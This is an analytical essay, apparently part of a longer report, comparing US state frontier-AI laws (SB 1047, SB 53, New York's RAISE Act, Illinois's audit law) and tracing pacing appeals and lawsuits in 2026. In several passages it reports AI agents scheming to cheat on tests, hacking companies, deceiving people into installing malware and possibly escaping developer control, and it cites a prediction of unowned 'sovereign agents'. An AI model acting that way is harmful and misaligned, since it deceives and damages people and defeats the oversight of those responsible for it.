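Some of the staff who gave warnings held senior posts at OpenAI, so the divide was not simply between worried researchers and optimistic managers. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had previously criticised SB 1047 and then worked for the Trump administration. In early September he predicted "sovereign agents", AI systems with no human owner and no single location where a person could "pull the plug". At about the same time, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that no laboratory should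 keep scaling up its models at maximum speed. Both men worked for a company that SB 1047's supporters had accused of bad faith.

The new warnings came after the terms of SB 53 and the RAISE Act were settled, so they could affect only what legislators did next, including the changes to SB 53 that OpenAI was by then requesting.

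## Why did the 2025 laws pass where SB 1047 failed?

Legislators passed all three bills, so whether they became law depended on the governors. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53 a year later. Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after its sponsors agreed to replace the text. The table compares the four texts, including both versions of the RAISE Act, on the features that could explain those decisions.

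| Feature | SB 1047 as vetoed, 2024 | SB 53 as signed, 2025 | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE as amended, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent harm | Take reasonable care; no release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Follow the company's own framework | Use appropriate safeguards; no deployment at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Follow the company's own framework |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None | None |
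| Shutdown capability | Required before training | None | None | None |
| Liability to the state | Penalties, damages, punitive damages, injunctions | Penalties | Penalties, injunctions | Penalties |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models that took over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, or over $10 million to fine-tune | Developers above 10^26 operations with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Same as SB 53 |

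Hochul, like Newsom with SB 1047, did not let the June version of RAISE take effect as the legislature had written it, but New York's practice of chapter amendments allowed her to sign the bill anyway. If the June version is counted as a failure, both texts that failed included a general duty to prevent unreasonable risk, which neither of the successful texts had. The June version did not require audits or a shutdown capability, so those provisions cannot be why Hochul wanted changes.

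SB 53 is broader than SB 1047 in that it sets no minimum training cost. According to the copy of the final bill in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), SB 1047 covered a newly trained model only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million. If cheaper chips let a large company train a model with more than 10^26 operations for $60 million, SB 53 would cover the model, but SB 1047 would not have. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, and SB 53 addresses the part of his complaint about expense.

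### The fine on a $100 million model

SB 1047 capped the fine for a first violation at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and the fine for a later violation at 30 per cent. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that spent just over $100 million on that computing, barely enough for the bill to apply, would have faced maximum fines of about $10 million and $30 million. The state could have imposed these fines only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

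The 2025 laws cap fines at fixed dollar amounts and allow them even if no harm has occurred. The penalty clause in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) sets SB 53's limit at $1 million per violation, even for repeat offenders. The table gives the largest fine this developer could face in each case.

| Violation | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE, June 2025 | RAISE, 2026 |
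|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, with no harm or imminent threat | None | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| First, causing harm | $10 million | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Second, causing harm | $30 million | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |

Once harm has occurred, SB 1047 and the June version of RAISE set the same maximum fines for a model of this size, but SB 1047's maximums rose with the cost of the model. For a $1 billion model, they would have been $100 million and $300 million, while RAISE's fixed limits would have stayed the same. SB 1047 also let the Attorney General seek damages, which after a catastrophe could have been far larger than the fine.

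The first row is more surprising. If a company failed to publish its safety plan and no harm resulted, SB 1047 would have imposed no percentage fine, although a court could have ordered the company to comply. Under SB 53, the state can fine it up to $1 million. SB 53 is therefore stricter about paperwork and much more lenient about disasters. Companies may find that easier to accept because they control whether they publish a document but cannot be sure of preventing every misuse of their models.

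The size of the fines probably mattered more to companies than to Newsom. In his veto message, he did not object to their size and called for severe consequences for bad actors.

### Did narrower duties win votes?

SB 53's lighter duties changed few votes in the California Senate, which passed the final version of SB 1047 by 30 to 9 and, according to LegiScan, SB 53 by 29 to 8. SB 53 also did not need its late concessions to get through the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which voted 10 to 0 for an earlier version that still provided for independent audits from 2030 and fines of up to $10 million. By September the committee's staff were calling the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". They attributed the cuts to opponents' concerns, which leaves open whether Newsom wanted them too.

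Research on earlier state AI laws suggests why lighter duties might still help a bill pass. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) combined a survey of 129 state legislative offices from late 2021 and early 2022 with four case studies of AI regulation in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It found that the parties cooperated at first, partly because neither yet owned the issue and legislators deferred to nonpartisan experts. Cooperation became harder as lobbyists organised and debate moved from "soft" measures to more robust policy tools. In those terms, California moved from a robust tool in SB 1047 to a soft measure in SB 53.

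The study is a limited guide to these bills. Only about 2 per cent of the legislators contacted took the survey, and the researchers studied only bills that became law, so they could not compare them with bills that failed. New York's bill also fits the pattern poorly. The June Senate text lists 13 senators as sponsors, including the Republicans George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo, and the Senate passed that version, with its ban and $30 million fines, by 58 to 1. The softer SB 53 had only Democratic authors.

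Narrower duties therefore explain the governors' signatures much better than they explain the legislators' votes. They are also the only explanation that fits all four texts in the comparison, but four texts and two governors are too few to show which cuts mattered. Illinois has since enacted an audit requirement, so a governor will not always refuse one.

### Support from developers

Developers resisted SB 53 less than they had SB 1047. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the 2024 bill. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Meta was mildly favourable, and OpenAI asked California to accept other commitments as compliance but did not register as an opponent. Newsom had worried publicly in 2024 about the effect on California's AI industry. He could now sign a frontier bill without strong opposition from the industry's largest companies.

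Newsom had, however, vetoed SB 1047 even though Musk backed it and Anthropic cautiously favoured it. Trade associations opposed both bills. In 2025, fewer large developers objected than in 2024, and they objected less strongly.

The companies' attitude is also hard to separate from what the bills required. *California's SB 53*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, credits the lighter obligations with satisfying "some but not all critics". If developers objected less because a bill required less of them, their attitude was not a separate cause of its success.

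The order of events in New York supports this reading. The four large developers that reportedly lobbied against RAISE supported it only after Hochul had signed it and settled the amendments. Their support therefore can't have led her to sign, although she may have expected that support.

### The governor's own experts

Newsom thought SB 1047 lacked the empirical basis he wanted. By the time SB 53 reached him, he had a report from a working group of experts he had chosen. The California Legislature cited the report twice in the bill's opening findings, which credit the working group with "sound principles" and refer to "the Governor's California Report". Assembly staff wrote that the bill sought to implement the report's recommendations. To veto the bill, Newsom would have had to explain what was wrong with advice he had requested.

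The experts' report is consistent with the timing in California, and it may explain why Newsom accepted a computing threshold he had criticised the year before. But it doesn't explain the bill's final terms, because Wiener's late amendments moved the bill away from the report's advice on outside evaluation and on thresholds based on a developer's size. If Newsom had mainly wanted a bill that followed the report, the July version would have been safer to send him.

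In New York the report had no official standing. It could influence Hochul's decision mostly through SB 53, which she used as her model.

Legislators also had stronger evidence of danger in 2025, as the findings in the two California bills reflect. In SB 1047, the legislature wrote that "future development" in AI might be used to create new threats. In SB 53, it wrote that models had already become more capable, citing the report and testimony at legislative hearings.

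Better evidence does little to explain why the governors signed the 2025 laws, though, because neither had disputed the danger. Newsom accepted it even as he vetoed SB 1047. Stronger evidence should also have led to stricter laws, but both states' laws impose lighter duties than SB 1047 would have. The evidence may have helped keep frontier AI on the legislature's agenda after the veto.

### Congress and the moratorium

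Federal inaction alone cannot explain why SB 1047 was vetoed in 2024 and the 2025 laws were signed, because Congress passed no frontier AI law in either year. In 2024 the law firm Covington & Burling wrote on its blog, Inside Global Tech, that SB 1047 could become a de facto American standard "in the absence of congressional action". Jacobson and colleagues found that states were filling the same gap as early as 2019.

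The proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws was new. The US Senate removed it from the tax and spending bill on 1 July 2025, and Wiener announced the expanded SB 53 eight days later. The moratorium could have blocked both states' laws, so its defeat helped make them possible. The threat of a moratorium may also have given governors a reason to show that states could regulate AI sensibly. When Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

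But the main evidence that the threat encouraged anyone is the timing, and a threat can also deter. Hochul signed RAISE about a week after President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. She had already been negotiating with the sponsors before the order, so her signature shows that it did not stop her but is little evidence that it encouraged her.

Federal pressure may better explain why the two laws are similar than why they passed. Opponents had long warned of a patchwork of conflicting state rules, and that complaint is weaker when two large states require nearly the same things.

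### From warnings to promises

The findings of SB 53 and of New York's amended RAISE Act both cite developers' voluntary safety frameworks. SB 1047's four findings covered California's lead in AI, the technology's benefits, the threats it might create and the state's role, but did not mention what companies had promised. This difference could suggest that supporters won because they shifted from relying on warnings to relying on promises.

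The history does not support that account. Wiener and committee staff had been citing companies' commitments since early 2024, and Newsom still vetoed SB 1047. Because supporters cited those commitments in both years, this argument alone cannot explain why they lost in 2024 and won in 2025. New York's sponsors also kept quoting executives' warnings through the summer of 2025.

Supporters' claim that the bill codified companies' existing promises was more accurate for SB 53 than for SB 1047. SB 1047 would have required a shutdown capability and annual audits, which companies had never promised and SB 53 does not require. The claim may have been more convincing as a result, but only because SB 53 required less.

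### An experiment on persuading legislators

A field experiment offers some evidence about what gets legislators' attention. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the experiment, which the two researchers ran in late 2021 with a non-partisan AI think tank. They emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States, randomly assigning each one of six messages. Every message invited the legislator to a webinar on AI that December.

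Some messages told a story, such as the growing competition between the United States and China or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered neutral expert information with a fact sheet. A control group received only basic information about the think tank and a link to its website. The researchers also varied the subject, emphasising economic and geopolitical effects in some emails and social and ethical effects in others.

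They then recorded whether legislators clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Stories raised engagement by 30 per cent relative to the control message, so if 10 in every 100 legislators had responded to the control message, about 13 would have responded to a story. Expert information did about as well. Economic and ethical subjects worked equally well, whatever the legislator's party.

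Random assignment makes this good evidence that the messages caused the difference in engagement. But legislators who opened a fact sheet did not necessarily agree with it, and the study did not measure votes. It also took place a year before the release of ChatGPT, when few legislators had dealt with AI. Its subjects were legislators, while governors decided whether these bills became law.

None of the stories the researchers describe was an executive's warning about the executive's own product. Such a warning is partly a story and partly expert testimony, so an experiment that compares the two cannot show how legislators would respond to a mixture. Still, neither kind of message clearly outperformed the other, which is a reason to doubt that Wiener's supporters gained much by replacing dramatic warnings with drier evidence.

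Schiff and Schiff also found that legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more, which fits with California and New York passing frontier laws first. Legislators in states that had not yet passed an AI law were also more likely to respond. Schiff and Schiff saw a dilemma, because the legislatures that most need information may be the least able to use it.

### How each governor got a narrower law

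Newsom got a narrower bill by vetoing SB 1047. Wiener had to start again, and he and his colleagues cut the new bill back before it reached Newsom. California went another year without a frontier AI law, and the sponsors of SB 1047 had nothing left to bargain with to recover the provisions they had lost.

Hochul bargained after the legislature had voted. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, legislators introduced the agreed amendments on 6 January 2026, less than three weeks after she signed the original bill, and the second chamber passed them on 11 March. New York took nine and a half months from the first vote to the final text.

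She needed the legislature to pass her changes, which gave Gounardes and Bores some bargaining power. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law firm's summary, describes how the amendments brought the bill closer to SB 53 on coverage and penalties. But the sponsors kept the 72-hour reporting deadline, and the state's Department of Financial Services can consider further reporting requirements, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* points out. The final law also keeps a clause from the June version that favours large developers by expressly letting them argue that someone or something else caused the harm, which California's law does not spell out.

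Newsom and Hochul both refused a general ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, but the difference in procedure makes Newsom look more hostile to regulation in 2024 than Hochul was in 2025. If Newsom had negotiated amendments to SB 1047 and signed it on the condition that they be adopted, California might have had a reduced version a year before SB 53.

California's law helped to produce New York's, because Hochul opened her negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53. If Newsom had vetoed SB 53 as well as SB 1047, Hochul would have had no enacted state law to copy, and would have had to work out her own terms with the sponsors or veto their bill. The two governors' signatures are therefore not independent evidence of what governors will accept.

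## Can executives' warnings support more than disclosure?

The California and New York laws require large developers to publish a plan for avoiding catastrophe and follow it. That is a modest response to executives who said that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. In 2026 legislators and campaigners asked for more, from outside audits to a court order against building more advanced models. An executive's warning can be evidence that a danger is grave, but it doesn't justify any of these demands by itself. Supporters must also show that the measure they want would reduce the danger and that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks.

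### The Illinois audit law

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Its sponsors were Representative Daniel Didech and Senator Mary Edly-Allen, both Democrats. The House passed it unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The law follows SB 53 on most points, including the computing threshold and the $500 million revenue test. It also requires annual independent audits, which the sponsors of SB 53 and the RAISE Act had dropped.

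The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* protects the auditor's independence by barring the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and by prohibiting fees that depend on the findings. The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may restrict note-taking and insist that the auditor read them on its premises. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's main duties, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

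Such an audit could have helped settle the dispute over the risk tiers missing from OpenAI's system cards. The Midas Project could only compare the documents OpenAI had published, whereas an auditor could have asked for the underlying assessments. But an Illinois auditor checks a company against its own framework, not an outside standard of safety. Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could do everything in its framework, pass the audit and still release a model that was "a risky thing to have out in the world". He wanted outside evaluators to judge whether models were ready for release.

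TechNet, the industry association, thought the bill already required too much of auditors. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee in May that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. That objection is stronger against Wisor's proposal than against the law. An auditor can check whether a company ran a promised test without judging whether the test was any good. Vague frameworks make the work more subjective, which is another reason to require precise ones.

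The sponsors relied more on events than on executives' forecasts. Didech said the harms were not theoretical, citing a mass shooting inspired by AI and an attack on a municipal water utility. The shooting is a poor example because a gunman who drew inspiration from a chatbot falls outside what the law covers: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, serious autonomous misconduct, and models that evade control. Didech also alluded to Anthropic's decision not to release Mythos to the public because it was too powerful a cyberweapon. That decision is better evidence than a speech because it was costly to Anthropic.

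The main argument for an audit is that companies may not do what they promise, which could be true whether the danger is large or small. Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, said in a release from the Illinois Senate Democrats that the law replaced "blind trust with verifiable disclosure". The audit therefore strengthens a transparency law without requiring companies to meet a set level of safety.

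Anthropic said in the same release that it had been the first AI laboratory to support the bill. OpenAI also supported it. Caitlin Niedermeyer, of its global affairs team, told an Illinois Senate committee in April that the federal government was still well placed to lead, but that California, New York and Illinois could set "a de facto national direction of travel". Legislators estimated that the three states made up about 40 per cent of the American AI market.

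No company has had to undergo an audit yet. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also adopted California's narrow definition of a reportable incident, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably still go unreported.

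### The lawmakers' appeal to the companies

On 3 September 2026, the lead legislators behind all three state laws called on every frontier laboratory to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*). The companies would negotiate the framework jointly, and third parties would verify it. The signatories, who included Wiener, Didech and Edly-Allen, thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe caused by the race to build more capable systems.

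The lawmakers quoted no executive and instead cited AI agents that had schemed to cheat on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. Wiener's announcement on the California State Senate's website, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, also mentioned GPT-6 Astra's "critical" cybersecurity rating.

The legislators addressed the companies directly because they expected AI to advance faster than "the current speed of government action". Their own laws were slow to take effect. The RAISE Act was still not in force almost 15 months after passing its first vote, and the first Illinois audits were 16 months away. They wrote that an agreement would not replace action by governments.

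The legislators' request for a joint agreement was surprising because they had argued for years that voluntary promises were not enough. Such an agreement would still ease the competitive pressure that Bores had blamed in 2025 for weaker testing, and outside verification would make cheating harder to hide. But the legislators proposed no penalty for a company that broke the agreement or left it.

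They also did not specify what the companies should limit, such as computing power, the use of AI in research or the timing of releases. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had said in a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of AI across the industry. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. If the employees were right, the companies could not have put a verified agreement into effect at once, but they could have started designing one. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines and a signatory, wanted the companies to start without waiting for the government.

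Nine days after the legislators' appeal, the heads of the leading laboratories backed a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest had endorsed it within nine hours. The appeal may have contributed, but *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) mentions a different trigger, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

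Amodei's plan included part of what the legislators wanted. He promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic, with offices, badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also hoped the leading companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from democratic governments. Altman said progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", but that pacing did not mean stopping.

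These promises to verify and to negotiate were not yet an agreement. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution warned that outside auditing would remain voluntary and under the companies' control until they settled the details and made them public. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful laboratories in one country would set the limits for everyone. His company competes with those laboratories, but the concern is reasonable, since the laboratories could also use an agreed speed limit to protect their lead.

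Competition law was a more immediate obstacle. On 18 September, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXAI, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They argued that the companies' public agreement to slow down was illegal and would reduce the value of the subscriptions. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman thought the companies could begin without one.

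The five legislators did not mention antitrust law, and a joint statement from them could not exempt anyone from it. The route they had chosen was faster than legislation but carried a legal risk that legislation would avoid, because companies following a pace set by law would not be making a deal with their rivals. President Trump, meanwhile, rejected the executives' calls for regulation.

### Sanders's letter and the data-centre bill

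Senator Bernie Sanders had already called for an immediate pause. In his letter of 10 August to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg, he quoted the scientists' warning from *Pacing the Frontier*, which Amodei himself had signed, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

The employees had asked for less than Sanders did. They wanted "the option to buy time", which someone can support without wanting to use it now. Sanders needed further evidence that it was time to stop. He cited the recent break-ins and news that people had for the first time used AI to create new viruses, which he feared could lead to biological weapons. The virus news is relevant to the danger Amodei had described in 2023, but making a virus in a laboratory is not the same as helping a novice make a weapon.

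Sanders ended by warning that he and his Senate colleagues would act if the companies did not. The companies did not all stop. In September, four of their leaders endorsed a slower pace that still allowed development to continue. Zuckerberg was not among them at the time.

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, had also introduced a bill in 2026 that would ban companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed a law to stop them from releasing products that threaten workers, civil rights or "the future of humanity". It would also ban exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections. The bill begins with warnings from the heads of AI companies and from Hinton and Bengio, followed by the 2023 call for a six-month pause and a 2025 statement on superintelligence.

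When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill, Ocasio-Cortez quoted Altman as saying that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The remark sounds at least half joking. She also said Altman had begged Congress in 2023 for regulation to prevent mass layoffs. In that testimony, Altman did ask for regulation, but he was optimistic about jobs. Sanders said industry leaders had themselves called for a pause, citing Musk's support for the 2023 letter.

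A ban on new data centres would slow the development of frontier models, because training them takes enormous computing power. But companies could keep training models in their existing data centres, and the ban would also affect harmless uses of AI that need the same buildings. Sanders said the ban should last until the government approved AI products before release, ordinary Americans shared in the economic gains, and data centres no longer raised electricity prices. An executive's warning about extinction might support the first condition, but not the other two, which need evidence about wages and electricity bills.

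Congress did not pass the bill. In November, after Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections, ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) noted that Congress had not yet regulated AI but might do so.

### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court. The groups want an order stopping the companies from developing more advanced models, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026). Such an order would go further than any of the state laws, none of which lets a court stop frontier development in general.

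The four non-profits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly;
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks;
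- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning harm to the health or comfort of the public at large. A private party can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if it has lost money or property. The non-profits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat.

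Their complaint, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), opens with the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs then cite Altman's remark about the end of the world, Amodei's 25 per cent estimate, Musk's warning of "civilization destruction" and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They comment, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

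Legislators use such quotations mainly as evidence that the danger is real. A court can also use them to decide what a company knew. In a negligence case, for example, a defendant is generally responsible only for harm it could reasonably have foreseen. Knowledge can matter in nuisance cases too. When California cities and counties sued lead-paint manufacturers, an appeals court required proof that the companies had known of the hazard when they promoted the paint. If a chief executive has publicly described a danger, it is hard for the company to claim later that nobody could have foreseen it.

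A legislator has reason to discount a warning that also served as advertising, but a plaintiff who only needs to show that the company had considered the danger can still use it. American courts generally let plaintiffs use a defendant's own statements against it. If the company replied that its chief executive had been exaggerating, it would be admitting that he had misled the public. California and Illinois both prohibit frontier developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

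The quotations differ in how much they prove about a company's knowledge. Altman made his remark in 2015, years before he became OpenAI's chief executive, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI knows now. Anthropic's share-offering documents are stronger evidence of what that company knows, because they are recent, formal statements by the company itself. In a version filed two days before the lawsuit, Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. But companies describe worst cases in these filings partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits, so the passage is better evidence that Anthropic foresaw the harm than that the harm is likely.

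Evidence that executives foresaw the danger would be most useful in a suit for damages after a catastrophe. The non-profits want to prevent a catastrophe, so they also have to persuade a judge that the danger is serious enough to justify stopping development and that the companies are breaking the law. No California statute bans developing artificial general intelligence. The non-profits have a stronger argument about hacking, which is illegal and has already happened, but a judge could respond by ordering stricter controls on testing without stopping development across the industry.

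State governments have also gone to court. Florida sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The motion may not have caused the pause, because OpenAI had also paused some training in August, before the motion. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate but coordinated suits that eight more state attorneys general filed on 14 October. Those states want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

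Florida's motion was still pending when the non-profits sued. A day after they filed, no defendant had responded in court and no judge had ruled on their claims.

### Will executives say less?

If plaintiffs can use a warning against the company that gave it, executives may stop giving warnings. Suppose two companies build equally dangerous models, and only one describes the danger in public. That company becomes easier to sue, and if it responds by keeping quiet, legislators learn less. American courts have a rule that addresses a similar problem with repairs, but no equivalent rule protects public warnings. If a company makes a product safer after an accident, an injured person generally cannot use the change to prove that the company had been negligent, because otherwise companies might hesitate to make repairs.

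There is some evidence that speaking openly exposes AI companies to criticism and legal risk. When OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies warned of a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, Public Citizen responded with a statement titled *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter*. Public Citizen later used executives' warnings in its lawsuit. The subscribers filed their antitrust suit six days after the executives publicly backed a slower pace, but the suit targeted the alleged agreement, and the subscribers said they did not object to companies asking the government for regulation. Altman's cautious Senate testimony in 2025 also shows that an executive can say less about danger when the audience is unsympathetic.

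So far, however, executives have kept warning about AI even after critics used their words against them. Former employees did this to Altman in 2024, and Sanders used the companies' own promises against them in a letter in August 2026. In the weeks after that letter, while Florida's first suit against OpenAI was under way, Altman and Amodei spoke more openly about danger. Amodei published his plan for a slowdown even though he knew it might raise antitrust problems.

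The plaintiffs sued Meta along with the others, even though the strongest language they attribute to Zuckerberg in their opening pages is that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns", including misuse and loss of human control. His milder words may make it harder for them to prove what the company knew.

Embarrassing quotations in a press release harm a company much less than an order to stop building its main product would. The executives' behaviour up to November 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond if a judge relied on their warnings to grant such an order. Company lawyers would then have a strong reason to review every interview.

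Some disclosures would continue because the law requires them. A company selling shares must tell investors about serious risks, and SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Illinois bans misleading statements but exempts those made reasonably and in good faith, which gives an honest developer some protection if its assessment turns out to be wrong. But an executive can refuse to guess the odds of a catastrophe without misleading anyone.

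Legislators could manage without most of those guesses, which were never strong evidence. They would lose more if fear of lawsuits discouraged employees from recording what went wrong in tests. The Illinois auditors will depend on those records, as will anyone who later tries to establish what a company knew.
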